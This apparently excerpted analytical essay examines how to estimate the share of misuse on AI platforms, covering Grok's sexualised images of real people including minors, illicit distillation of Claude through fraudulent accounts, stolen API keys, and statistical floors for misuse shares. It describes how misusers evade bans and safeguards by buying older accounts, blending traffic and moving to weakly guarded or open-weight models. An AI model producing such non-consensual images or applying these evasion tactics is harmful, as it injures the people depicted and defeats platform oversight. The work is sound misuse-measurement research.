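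The estimates agree much less about children. Bouchaud found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample, compared with the Center's 0.5%. A threefold difference between counts of 30 and 101 is too large to be due to chance. The periods and definitions differ, and it is harder to judge whether someone in an altered photo is 17 or 19 than whether they are wearing a bikini. Applying Bouchaud's share to 4.6 million images would give about 7,000 images of children instead of 23,000.

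Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day in early January, compared with 11,400 an hour from the Center's total. Oh's share was higher, though, with 85% of Grok's images sexualised, according to TechSpot. Oh's two figures imply about 190,000 images a day, while the newspaper's total averages 490,000. Either Oh chose a quiet day or Oh's collection missed many images. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, found only about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the part of the stream it observed on 31 December, according to Indicator. A small sample of the stream can give a good estimate of the share, but a raw count from it will underestimate the total.

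### Sexualised images and abuse

The Center didn't examine the users' prompts or the original photos, so it couldn't tell whether an image was an edit or entirely new, whether the original was already sexualised, or whether the person shown had agreed. Musk's bikini picture would meet its definition, as would a picture that a swimwear model had asked Grok to brighten.

Some later accounts dropped this distinction. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), a summary written by AI, describes all three million images as non-consensual. Many surely were. In Bouchaud's data, 95% of mentions of Grok were replies to other posts, and nearly all of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. But those figures cover every kind of request, including questions, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the three million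 images lacked consent.

The Center's definition also leaves out some abuse. Bouchaud describes users asking Grok to put a girl in an SS uniform and to turn her into an obese orc. The resulting images could be cruel without being sexualised, and the 65% would not include them.

X and xAI did not respond to the New York Times' request for comment. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", which doesn't contradict the Center's estimate, since a sexualised image of a child may show them in a bikini rather than naked. X said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Neither company seems to have published its own estimate of the share, although they have the prompts and original photos that the outside researchers lacked.

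### After the restrictions

On 9 January (8 January according to the New York Times), X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop the account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Conger and colleagues found that the account then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

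The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from about half to fewer than 10% by 13–14 January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). The organisation takes this as a sign of new safeguards, but the users had also changed. Verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and nearly all of them afterwards. If 10% of verified users' images had always shown people in minimal attire, compared with 65% of everyone else's, the overall share would have fallen from 53% to about 10% without any new safeguard. Comparing verified users' images before and after 9 January would show how much of the fall came from the change in users.

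Reuters wrote its own prompts to test Grok's safeguards. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still made sexualised images when told that the subjects had not consented. Grok complied less often in a second round, but Reuters couldn't determine whether the cause was a change in the model, a change in policy or chance. The tests measured how often Grok complied, so even a clear drop would not have shown how often users asked for such images.

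### A later estimate that examined the requests

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. Grok had posted an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available for 50,041. An open-source AI model flagged 2,643 conversations as ones in which a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. One researcher reviewed all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations with available images.

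The study couldn't establish consent either, but it came closer. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, users wrote as if they were the person in the photo. Leaving these out lowers the share from 3.05% to 2.94%. This range reflects two ways of treating consent and isn't a confidence interval.

Missed cases could matter more. To check the model, three researchers labelled 100 conversations that it had flagged and 100 that it hadn't. The reported sensitivity of about 98% corresponds to roughly one missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations. If the model missed a case in 1% of all 47,398 unflagged conversations, there were another 474 cases, and the share was about 4%. One missed case is too few for a reliable correction, but the 98% applies to a sample in which half the conversations were flagged, compared with about 5% of the full set.

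The collection method may also have affected the share. X had refused to give the researchers data they requested under the EU's Digital Services Act, so they used ten of their own accounts to load Grok's latest replies at random times, about twenty conversations per load. A conversation in a quiet hour was therefore more likely to enter the sample than one in a busy hour. If abusive requests were more common late at night, for example, the estimate would be too high.

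The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases. Without those nine, the share would have been about 2.4%. The share also depends on the unit counted, since the same cases involved 4.2% of the users who requested images but made up only 0.07% of all the conversations collected.

The 65% and 3% figures measure different things, so they don't show that abuse fell. The Center counted anything sexualised, while Fontana and colleagues, who had no comparable data from before the restrictions, required an explicit request about a real person. Fontana and colleagues say they can't tell whether the share rose or fell.

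### Private use in the Grok app

The January restrictions applied to Grok's account on X, but users could still generate sexual content privately in the Grok app and on its website. Some of the misuse may have moved there, as some darknet trade moved from Bitcoin to Monero. The Center estimated that Grok had been posting about 270,000 sexualised images a day on X. If users moved a tenth of that activity to the app, outsiders would no longer see about 27,000 images a day.

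There is evidence of serious misuse in the app, but no estimate of its share. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It doesn't explain how it selected the conversations, so the finding can't be applied to all use of the app.

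Regulators can demand data that researchers can't get. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January and has used its legal powers to obtain information from the company. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, says the case now focuses on illegal content but gives no estimate of the share. Ofcom hasn't yet decided whether X broke the law. The European Commission's investigation, opened on 26 January, was also pending in early December. Neither investigation is certain to reveal much about private use. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because British online safety law generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can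 share them with each other on the service.

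## Fraudulent accounts and stolen keys: misuse hidden in ordinary traffic

Grok posted its images in public, so outsiders could collect and label them. But most use of AI services is private, and some people who misuse these services try to look like ordinary customers. In 2026, Anthropic reported that rival AI companies had used thousands of false accounts to collect millions of Claude's answers, and that hackers had stolen Anthropic customers' credentials and worked under those customers' names.

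### Training a competitor on Claude's answers

In distillation, developers put many questions to a strong "teacher" AI model, then train a weaker "student" model to imitate the answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Illicit distillation means collecting answers in bulk from another company's model, against that company's rules, to train a competing model.

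Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

By September, Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It published counts for five of them, from which the daily averages below follow:

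| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals are a poor comparison because they cover very different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high.

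Alibaba's campaign is the largest that Anthropic has measured, and its count has already changed. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a letter of 10 June in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or 640,000 a day. If the letter's count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges in the later count came after 5 June, an average of 2.2 million a day. Either the campaign's daily volume more than tripled, or Anthropic later traced more of the spring traffic to Alibaba. Chainalysis's revisions to its crime totals raised the same problem.

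### The companies' replies

The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June.

China's Ministry of Commerce has responded to similar accusations from the United States that Moonshot distilled American models to build its Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

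On 8 September, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint warning. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (2026). Anthropic's longer report came out two days later, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The companies don't seem to have answered the report publicly.

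Outsiders can't check the counts, because only Anthropic has the traffic. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, data attached to requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports American limits on chip exports to China, which it says its findings help to justify.

The agencies' warning supports the list of companies better than the numbers. Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's September report. But according to MeriTalk, the agencies describe the amount only as billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) across millions of interactions, which is too vague to confirm a figure of 151 million. The agencies may also have obtained much of their information from the AI companies.

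### What volume reveals

Illicit distillation is easier to recognise in aggregate than in a single conversation, because training a model takes a great many answers on subjects useful for training, such as coding and reasoning. A fraudster may need only one convincing letter. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts form a pattern, much like the search-engine keyword requests that Clio found.

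The platform's total traffic would still be a poor indicator. Suppose a platform handles 300 million exchanges a day from 20 million accounts, and its traffic normally varies by 5% from day to day. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. On this platform, it would add about 1% to the exchanges and 0.02% to the accounts, too little to notice. A breakdown by task would show it much more clearly. If ordinary users asked for a million solutions to difficult programming problems a day, and the whole campaign asked for the same, the daily total would rise to nearly 4 million.

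Fraud can also involve a lot of traffic. In April, a Chinese app studio used Claude to write roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks for more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. At least 25,000 users talked to them, and the studio had advertised the service as fully human. Anthropic found that the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange, because each looked like ordinary role-play.

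Anthropic found in its own research that a student model can improve significantly with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Distillers may therefore be able to keep copying models while sending less traffic.

### Why simple counts miss mixed traffic

Counting exchanges per account would catch some campaigns and miss others. Alibaba's campaign averaged about 860 exchanges per account per day at its peak. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. Xiaomi averaged about 13. If all the accounts were close to these averages, a threshold of 100 a day would flag only Alibaba's, while a threshold of five would flag all of them, along with many people who use Claude a lot.

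The number of fraudulent accounts isn't a much better measure of misuse. The almost 25,000 accounts in the June letter equal only 0.2% of the 11.4 million that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026, so the ban total would have looked the same without the largest distillation campaign on record. Counting fraudulent accounts also misses part of the traffic, because the services that resell access to Claude often use credentials stolen from legitimate customers.

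These resellers also serve customers who have nothing to do with distillation. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the two kinds of traffic. Suppose such a network sends a million requests a day, a fifth of them for distillation. All one million requests break Anthropic's rules, because the resale itself is unauthorised, but only 200,000 help to train a competitor. An analyst can't work out that share from the number of accounts or their total traffic.

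In other cases, a single request was both ordinary use and material for distillation. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar with programmers who used its models through certain coding tools. A programmer's question would have been genuine and could have been identical to one from a paying Claude customer, except for who forwarded it and what they did with the answer.

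### Evidence that misusers adapt

The network may have mixed its traffic to make detection harder, as Anthropic says, but a reseller with many customers would have mixed traffic even if it had nothing to hide. MiniMax's behaviour is also ambiguous. It redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the release, which shows that distillers can change their traffic quickly, but it was responding to a better product, not to surveillance.

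Alibaba's response to a ban is stronger evidence. It had been using a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned them, it quickly moved its traffic to another pool. A count of active accounts in the first pool would have fallen to zero even though the campaign continued.

Zhipu tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up after Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful. Anthropic observed Zhipu's employees switching to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. An indicator that covered only Fable would have recorded a success, and even one that covered all of Claude would have missed the activity that moved to the other company.

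Other American providers face the same problem. The agencies' warning also covers OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk. Google published an account of such attacks in 2026. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to a House committee on China, cites a memo on the subject that OpenAI sent the committee in February. Distillers can use several providers at once, so one provider's count may fall while the total rises.

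In all these cases, the companies were reacting to bans, safeguards or new products. None is known to have changed its traffic because of a published indicator, the way some scientists apparently stopped writing "delve". But a company that replaces thousands of banned accounts would presumably also respond to an indicator that led to bans.

### Three weeks on a customer's key

An API key is a secret code that software sends with each request so that the provider knows which customer to bill. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at the customer's expense, and the provider records the requests as the customer's.

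Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it, took such keys from several of their victims. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic reports that they broke into a French retail chain and probed an identity platform. Anthropic also says the attackers stole the keys from its customers and never broke into its own systems.

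The hackers didn't need to open an account, so a weekly count of fraudulent accounts would have stayed at zero. The attacks might not have stood out in the traffic either. If the key's owner normally sent 200,000 requests a day and the hackers added 10,000, the owner's traffic would have risen by 5%, which could easily be normal growth. The owner might have noticed the higher bill before Anthropic detected the attacks.

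A French-speaking hacktivist, or politically motivated hacker, ran a month-long campaign in spring 2026 entirely on stolen keys. According to Anthropic, the hacktivist's software blended the attack traffic with the key owners' traffic. The intention to hide is clearer here than in the reseller's case, because the owners' traffic had no other connection with the hacktivist's.

A sample of conversations would also miss these cases if it excluded API traffic, as the samples in OpenAI's study of model misbehaviour and the outside studies using Clio did. Better labelling of the sampled conversations can't correct for that omission.

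Even with access to all the traffic, an analyst has no obvious way to count a stolen key. In the example above, about 5% of the requests on the customer's account are misuse. An analyst measuring the share of accounts would have to classify the whole account as misused or not, and classifying it as misused would add the victim to the total of misusers.

### Small shares and serious harm

The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media, and got into the internal systems of at least 14. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one political campaign platform, then set up a dark web search service where anyone could look up people connected with the targeted movement by name.

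Anthropic doesn't say how many requests any of this took, but they were probably a tiny share of Claude's traffic. If the ShinyHunters affiliates sent 10,000 requests a day for three weeks, their total of 210,000 would be less than two hours of Alibaba's peak traffic.

Measuring misuse as a share of requests gives each of those 210,000 requests the same weight as one that helped Alibaba's Qwen models to write better code. Suppose a platform handles a billion requests in a month. Distillers send 10 million of them, and hackers who break into ten organisations send 100,000, so misuse makes up 1.01% of requests. The next month, the company stops half the distillation, but the hackers send 200,000 requests and break into twenty organisations. Misuse falls to 0.52% of requests, although twice as many organisations have been attacked.

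Publishing a separate share for each kind of misuse would reveal the change, since hacking would rise from 0.01% to 0.02%. But at shares that small, a labeller's false positives could easily outnumber the real cases and make the doubling hard to see.

Pinterest weights each post by its number of views, but AI platforms have no equivalent measure for harm. The dating apps deceived at least 25,000 people with an average of 94 messages each. A company could count victims instead of messages, but it would then have to compare someone deceived on a dating app with someone whose political opinions were stolen, and often won't know how many victims there were.

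### Inferring shares from published cases

Anthropic chose atypical cases for its September report, so the number of cases in each category doesn't show how common that category is. The report describes nine influence operations, while The Next Web counts six cases of weapons software and five of biological research. These counts don't establish that people use Claude for influence operations nearly twice as often as for dangerous biology.

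Suppose investigators find 900 petty scams and 100 hacking operations. The scams are mostly alike, so the investigators publish one in a hundred of them, but one in five of the hacking operations. Their report contains 9 scams and 20 hacking operations. Hacking makes up 69% of the published cases but only 10% of the cases they found, and they may have missed many more of one kind than the other.

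The same problem affects shares within a category. In most of the hacking cases that Anthropic published, Claude carried out or coordinated attacks instead of answering questions. Such cases are newer and more interesting than a request for help with a phishing email, so Anthropic was more likely to choose them. Similarly, only one case in the report, a distillation campaign, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Their safeguards may explain this, but Fable 5 was also available for only part of the period.

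The cases can still set a minimum for the share of misuse. If Anthropic handled 50 billion exchanges from May to July, for example, Alibaba's 151 million would make illicit distillation at least 0.3% of the total, assuming Anthropic identified the traffic correctly. Anthropic hasn't published its total, so nobody outside the company can calculate the actual minimum.

A systematic search is more informative than a selection of striking cases. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have had military uses. The search covered only one unusual group, so its results can't be used to estimate the share of dangerous research among all users.

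Even a full list of bans by reason could be misleading. In two of the biology cases, researchers used Claude to redesign toxins for what they described as mainly medical purposes. Anthropic was concerned that the work could also have produced weapons, but it banned the accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions. The list would group these accounts with others whose only violation was using Claude from an unsupported country.

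## Applying the news method to an AI platform whose misusers adapt

Gravino and colleagues estimated the share of questionable news in Italy from two totals, web searches (demand) and published articles (supply). An AI platform has rough counterparts to both. Demand is what people want from the AI. The provider can see it in the requests it receives, and outsiders can see part of it in web searches. Supply is the requests the AI answers, and the gap between demand and supply is mostly refusals.

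However, the questionable outlets in Italy were suppliers, and their articles went into the same database as everyone else's. When they filled a gap that newspapers had left, their share of the database rose. On an AI platform, the misusers are customers and the company is the only supplier. If the AI refuses a request, the customer can take it to another service, and the company's traffic won't include what happens there.

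### Refusals as a measure of the gap

Suppose a platform receives 10 million requests a week, of which 100,000 are harmful, and it refuses 30% of the harmful ones. Some months later, the number of refusals has doubled. Twice as many harmful requests may be arriving, or the company may have begun to refuse 80% of them and driven a quarter of the misuse elsewhere:

| Situation | Harmful requests | Refused | Answered | Harmful share of all requests |
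|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100,000 | 30,000 | 70,000 | 1% |
| More misuse | 200,000 | 60,000 | 140,000 | 1.98% |
| Stricter refusals | 75,000 | 60,000 | 15,000 | 0.75% |

The gap is equally wide in the last two rows, but the share has doubled in one and fallen by a quarter in the other. An index calibrated while misuse was growing would move in the wrong direction after a change in safeguards. The example also leaves out mistaken refusals and people who rephrase their requests. Someone who tries five times before giving up adds five refusals and five harmful requests, though they wanted only one thing.

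The Italian indicators would hardly change in response to rare misuse. K, the cosine distance between what people searched for and what the press covered, depends mostly on the largest topics. If 70% of requests concern coding, 29% writing and 1% hacking, and the AI refuses four-fifths of the hacking requests and answers everything else, K between requests and answers is about 0.00006. Refusing all the hacking requests would raise it to about 0.00009. E, the error in predicting total coverage, would also hardly change, because rare misuse adds little to the total. A provider could measure the gap for hacking alone, but it would first have to sort requests by topic, and then it could count the hacking requests directly.

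### Where refused users go

Users whom a platform refuses can turn to open-weight models. Developers publish these models' files, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy privately. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and nobody can monitor the use of such models centrally.

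The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated users as the greater concern. The most capable misusers may therefore leave a platform while the careless ones stay. If so, the platform's share of misuse will fall, but much of the serious harm will continue elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case in which a refusal didn't stop the misuse. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's reports also mentioned locally run copies of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, though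 OpenAI doesn't say that these replaced ChatGPT in this campaign.

OpenAI found out only because the user came back for help with the paperwork. Most people who leave presumably don't come back. The Next Web mentions another banned user whose surveillance system also ran on local models, so the ban didn't affect it.

People also split a single operation across several companies' AI tools. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine phishing software that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI could have counted the requests for help with the software, but not the phishing messages.

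Some demand may never reach a monitored platform. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines 41 days of posts on a 4chan board where people ask strangers to make AI-generated nude images of someone. Of the requests, 22.60% received a response, and the people who made the images mostly used open-source models. Outsiders can observe both demand and supply there, so the board resembles the Italian news market more than ChatGPT does. But a provider's refusal figures would include one of these requests only if the person had tried that provider first.

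### The nearest published attempt

No published study seems to have applied the news method to misuse of an AI platform. The closest study is about schoolwork. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (Huntington-Klein, 2026) infers where in the United States students used ChatGPT heavily from how far traffic fell in the summer holidays.

The measure was average activity when nearly all schools were open, divided by average activity from 16 June to 15 August, when nearly all were closed. Activity meant Google searches for "chatgpt" or, in 15 states, visits to OpenAI's sites estimated by the traffic-measurement company Similarweb. The correlation between the two sources was at least 0.939 in every state. In 2023 and 2024, activity was more than 50% higher in term time than in summer, but in 2025 the difference disappeared.

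Students had no reason to hide from this indicator. Huntington-Klein attributes the missing summer dip in 2025 to faster growth in other uses. Between 2024 and 2025, personal use rose by about 700% and work use, which includes schoolwork, by about 200%. Work's share of activity fell from 47% to 27%. Huntington-Klein thinks it unlikely that students stopped using ChatGPT, and a move from the website to the app doesn't explain the change, because mobile app data showed no summer dip either.

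That probably accounts for only part of the change. If term-time activity was 50% above the summer level, it fell by a third in summer. Reducing that drop in proportion to the fall from 47% to 27% gives a drop of 19%, which would still put term-time activity about 24% above the summer level. Rapid growth during 2025 might have hidden the rest by raising summer traffic above its spring level. Whatever the full explanation, drift alone was enough to make the indicator stop working within three years.

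TechRadar similarly concluded from seasonal traffic in one platform's data that students account for a large part of ChatGPT's daily activity. Futurism cites a Rutgers University study of 10,000 ChatGPT prompts in which student use closely followed the academic calendar. But traffic would dip in summer whether students had ChatGPT write their essays or asked it to explain photosynthesis, so estimating cheating would require another indicator.

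### A model with one pattern

A provider might do better with a pattern that is more common in misuse than in ordinary use. Suppose the pattern is that a request comes from an account less than a week old. New accounts send b = 4% of ordinary requests but m = 60% of misuse, because the company keeps banning the misusers' accounts and they keep opening new ones. If π is the share of misuse, the fraction of all requests that come from new accounts is:

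x = (1 − π)·b + π·m

This is the same mixture that researchers used to estimate the share of AI-written text, with new accounts in place of marker words. Solving for π gives:

π = (x − b) / (m − b)

On a platform with 10 million requests a week and a misuse share of 1%, new accounts send 396,000 of the 9.9 million ordinary requests (4%) and 60,000 of the 100,000 harmful ones (60%). That is 4.56% of all requests, and the formula correctly gives (4.56 − 4)/(60 − 4), or 1%. The company needs labelled requests to learn b and m, but afterwards it only has to count requests from new accounts.

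Now suppose most misusers start buying older accounts, so m falls to 18%. New accounts then send 396,000 ordinary and 18,000 harmful requests, and x falls to 4.14%. The old formula gives 0.14/56, or 0.25%. The estimate has fallen by three-quarters, although there is as much misuse as before.

Drift can produce the opposite error. If an advertising campaign attracts honest newcomers and raises b to 4.56%, x will be 4.56% even if nobody misuses the platform, but the old formula will still give a misuse share of 1%.

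The value of b can drift as the mix of languages changes, even if nobody changes their habits. Tamkin and colleagues found that people use Claude differently in different languages. Elder care, for example, comes up unusually often in Japanese. Suppose new accounts send 3.5% of ordinary requests in most languages but 6% in one language that makes up a fifth of the traffic. The average, b, is then 4%. If that language grows to just over 42% of the traffic, b rises to 4.56%. The company could prevent this error by calculating x and b separately for each language.

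Someone who knows only that x is 4.56% can't choose between these possibilities:

| New accounts' share of ordinary requests (b) | New accounts' share of misuse (m) | Misuse share (π) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.56% | 60% | 0% |
| 4% | 100% | 0.58% |
| 4% | 60% | 1% |
| 4% | 18% | 4% |
| 4% | 6% | 28% |

Adding more patterns doesn't solve the problem by itself, because each one adds an observed total but also its own b and m, so there are still more unknowns than equations. But if one pattern gives an estimate of 0.25% and another gives 1%, the difference may be a sign that something has changed.

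### A floor for the share of misuse

The company can still calculate a minimum without knowing m. New accounts can't send more than 100% of the misuse, so m is at most 1. Replacing m with 1 in the equation for x gives:

x ≤ (1 − π)·b + π = b + π·(1 − b)

Rearranging this gives the floor:

π ≥ (x − b) / (1 − b)

With x at 4.56% and b at 4%, the floor on the share of misuse is 0.56/96, or 0.58%. Holzwarth and colleagues used the same formula for AI-written papers. After the misusers buy older accounts, x drops to 4.14% and the floor to 0.14/96, or about 0.15%. This floor is still correct, since the true share is 1%, but it is much less useful. If the misusers copy the ordinary profile exactly, m is also 4%, so x is 4% whatever the share of misuse, and the floor is zero.

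The floor is only as reliable as b. If b has drifted to 4.56% and the company still uses 4%, it will report a floor of 0.58% on a platform with no misuse. A cautious analyst would use the highest plausible b. If that is 4.3%, for example, the floor falls to 0.27%.

Misusers can also overdo the disguise by avoiding new accounts completely. In that case x falls to 3.96%, and the old formula gives an impossible share of −0.07%. The company can then apply the floor formula to older accounts, which send 96% of ordinary requests and now 96.04% of all requests. The floor is 0.04/4, or 1%, the true share. In practice the company would have to know b extremely precisely to trust a difference of 0.04 points.

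Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, studied the general problem of having labelled examples of ordinary items but none of the unusual ones. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) sets out the result for any kind of item:

largest possible ordinary share = smallest value of F(A)/H(A)

A is any category of requests, F(A) is its fraction of all traffic, and H(A) is its fraction of ordinary traffic. For older accounts, F(A)/H(A) is 95.44/96, or 99.42%. Ordinary requests can therefore make up at most 99.42% of the traffic, so at least 0.58% is misuse. Searching over many categories may find a smaller ratio, which would raise this minimum.

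The highest floor equals the true share only if misuse is irreducible, meaning that it isn't itself a mixture that contains some ordinary traffic. This requires categories of request that misusers make at only a tiny fraction of the rate that ordinary users do. If misusers make every kind of request at least 40% as often as ordinary users do, at least 40% of their traffic is indistinguishable from ordinary traffic, and no choice of categories can raise the floor above 60% of the true share. If they make every kind of request exactly as often as ordinary users do, the floor is zero.

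*Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) says that irreducibility fails when every item could belong to either class. Requests to an AI are often like that, since a fraudster and a bank employee might both ask for a polite letter about an overdue payment. The claim is a little too strong, because *Class Proportion Estimation* gives an example of two overlapping bell curves that still meet the condition, since far enough out one kind of item becomes vanishingly rare compared with the other. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more general condition that covers some cases where irreducibility fails. But if misuse looks exactly like ordinary use, the totals are the same at every share of misuse, so no method can recover the share from them.

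The examples of ordinary traffic may also contain some misuse. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, faced a similar problem with detectors for nuclear material, which can't provide a pure sample of either neutrons or gamma rays. Suppose the AI company estimates b from long-standing business customers, and thieves using stolen keys send 0.2% of those customers' requests. If the thieves' requests match the pattern 60% of the time, like other misuse, the company will estimate b as 4.11% instead of 4%. The floor then falls from 0.58% to 0.47%, so in this case it is still correct but lower than it needs to be.

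### Why more traffic doesn't help much

Large platforms have so many requests that chance hardly affects x. It does not follow that the estimate of misuse is accurate. This table assumes that the company uses b = 4% and m = 60%, and that the true share is 1%:

| Requests counted | 95% margin from chance | Error if b is really 4.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | ±0.73 points | +0.18 points |
| 10 million | ±0.02 points | +0.18 points |
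| 1 billion | ±0.002 points | +0.18 points |

With 10,000 requests, chance causes more error than the drift in b. With 10 million, the drift causes an error about eight times the margin of error, and increasing the sample to a billion only narrows the margin around the wrong estimate. The margins are also somewhat too narrow because they treat requests as independent, when one account may send thousands.

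### When misusers have a reason to adapt

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once authorities use them for control. Robert Lucas made a related criticism of economic models in 1976. People choose how to behave partly in response to policy, so a relation that economists measured under one policy may not hold under another. In the example, m is 60% when the company only counts new accounts, and there is no reason to expect m to stay at 60% once the company starts banning them.

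Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification, and Moritz Hardt and colleagues formalised it in 2016. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) uses the standard model, in which each person changes their features to maximise their benefit minus the cost of the change.

Suppose a ban costs a scammer $10 in lost work. The company starts to investigate new accounts and bans half of those that scammers use, but only 5% of scammers' older accounts. A scammer then expects to lose $5 on a new account and $0.50 on an older one, so will pay up to $4.50 extra for an older account. If scammers who send 70% of the misuse from new accounts can buy older ones for less than that, m falls from 60% to 18%, as in the earlier example. If the company only counts new accounts and bans both kinds at the same rate, buying an older account doesn't reduce a scammer's expected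 loss.

An indicator that the company uses only for measurement therefore gives misusers much less reason to adapt. A scammer who sends 1,000 of the platform's 10 million requests can hardly change x and gains nothing if the estimate falls. A company engaged in distillation might send 1% of the traffic, and would have more reason to care if a high estimate led to stricter rules. Misusers also can't be sure that a provider will never use a published indicator for bans. People may also adapt without any threat of a ban, as some scientists did when they began to avoid "delve".

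Acting on an indicator can bias it even if nobody adapts. Suppose the company bans the new accounts behind 30,000 harmful requests a week, which is half of the misuse from new accounts, and those misusers never return. The remaining 70,000 harmful requests make up 0.70% of the traffic, but x falls to 4.27% and the formula gives 0.49%. The formula exaggerates the company's success because the bans removed only misuse from new accounts, which now produce a smaller share of the remaining misuse than the formula assumes.

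A published estimate can also change the true share. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this kind of problem performative prediction in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which someone fits a model, the model's use changes the data, and they have to refit it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts the economist Oskar Morgenstern's earlier argument that any influential economic forecast would invalidate itself by changing what people did. Later scholars replied that a forecaster could, in principle, choose a forecast that remains correct after people react to it.

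For example, suppose a higher published estimate makes the company strengthen its safeguards, so that the true share is 1.2% minus half the published figure. An estimate of 1.2% would be wrong once published, because misuse would fall to 0.6%. The accurate estimate to publish would be 0.8%, since the true share would then also be 0.8%.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible in this sense, but also shows that it is often undesirable. In the example, the wrong estimate of 1.2% leads to less misuse than the correct one. The result is also hard to use on an AI platform, because the forecaster would need to know how misuse had responded to earlier estimates, and that requires knowing the true share.

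### Random audits and planted cases

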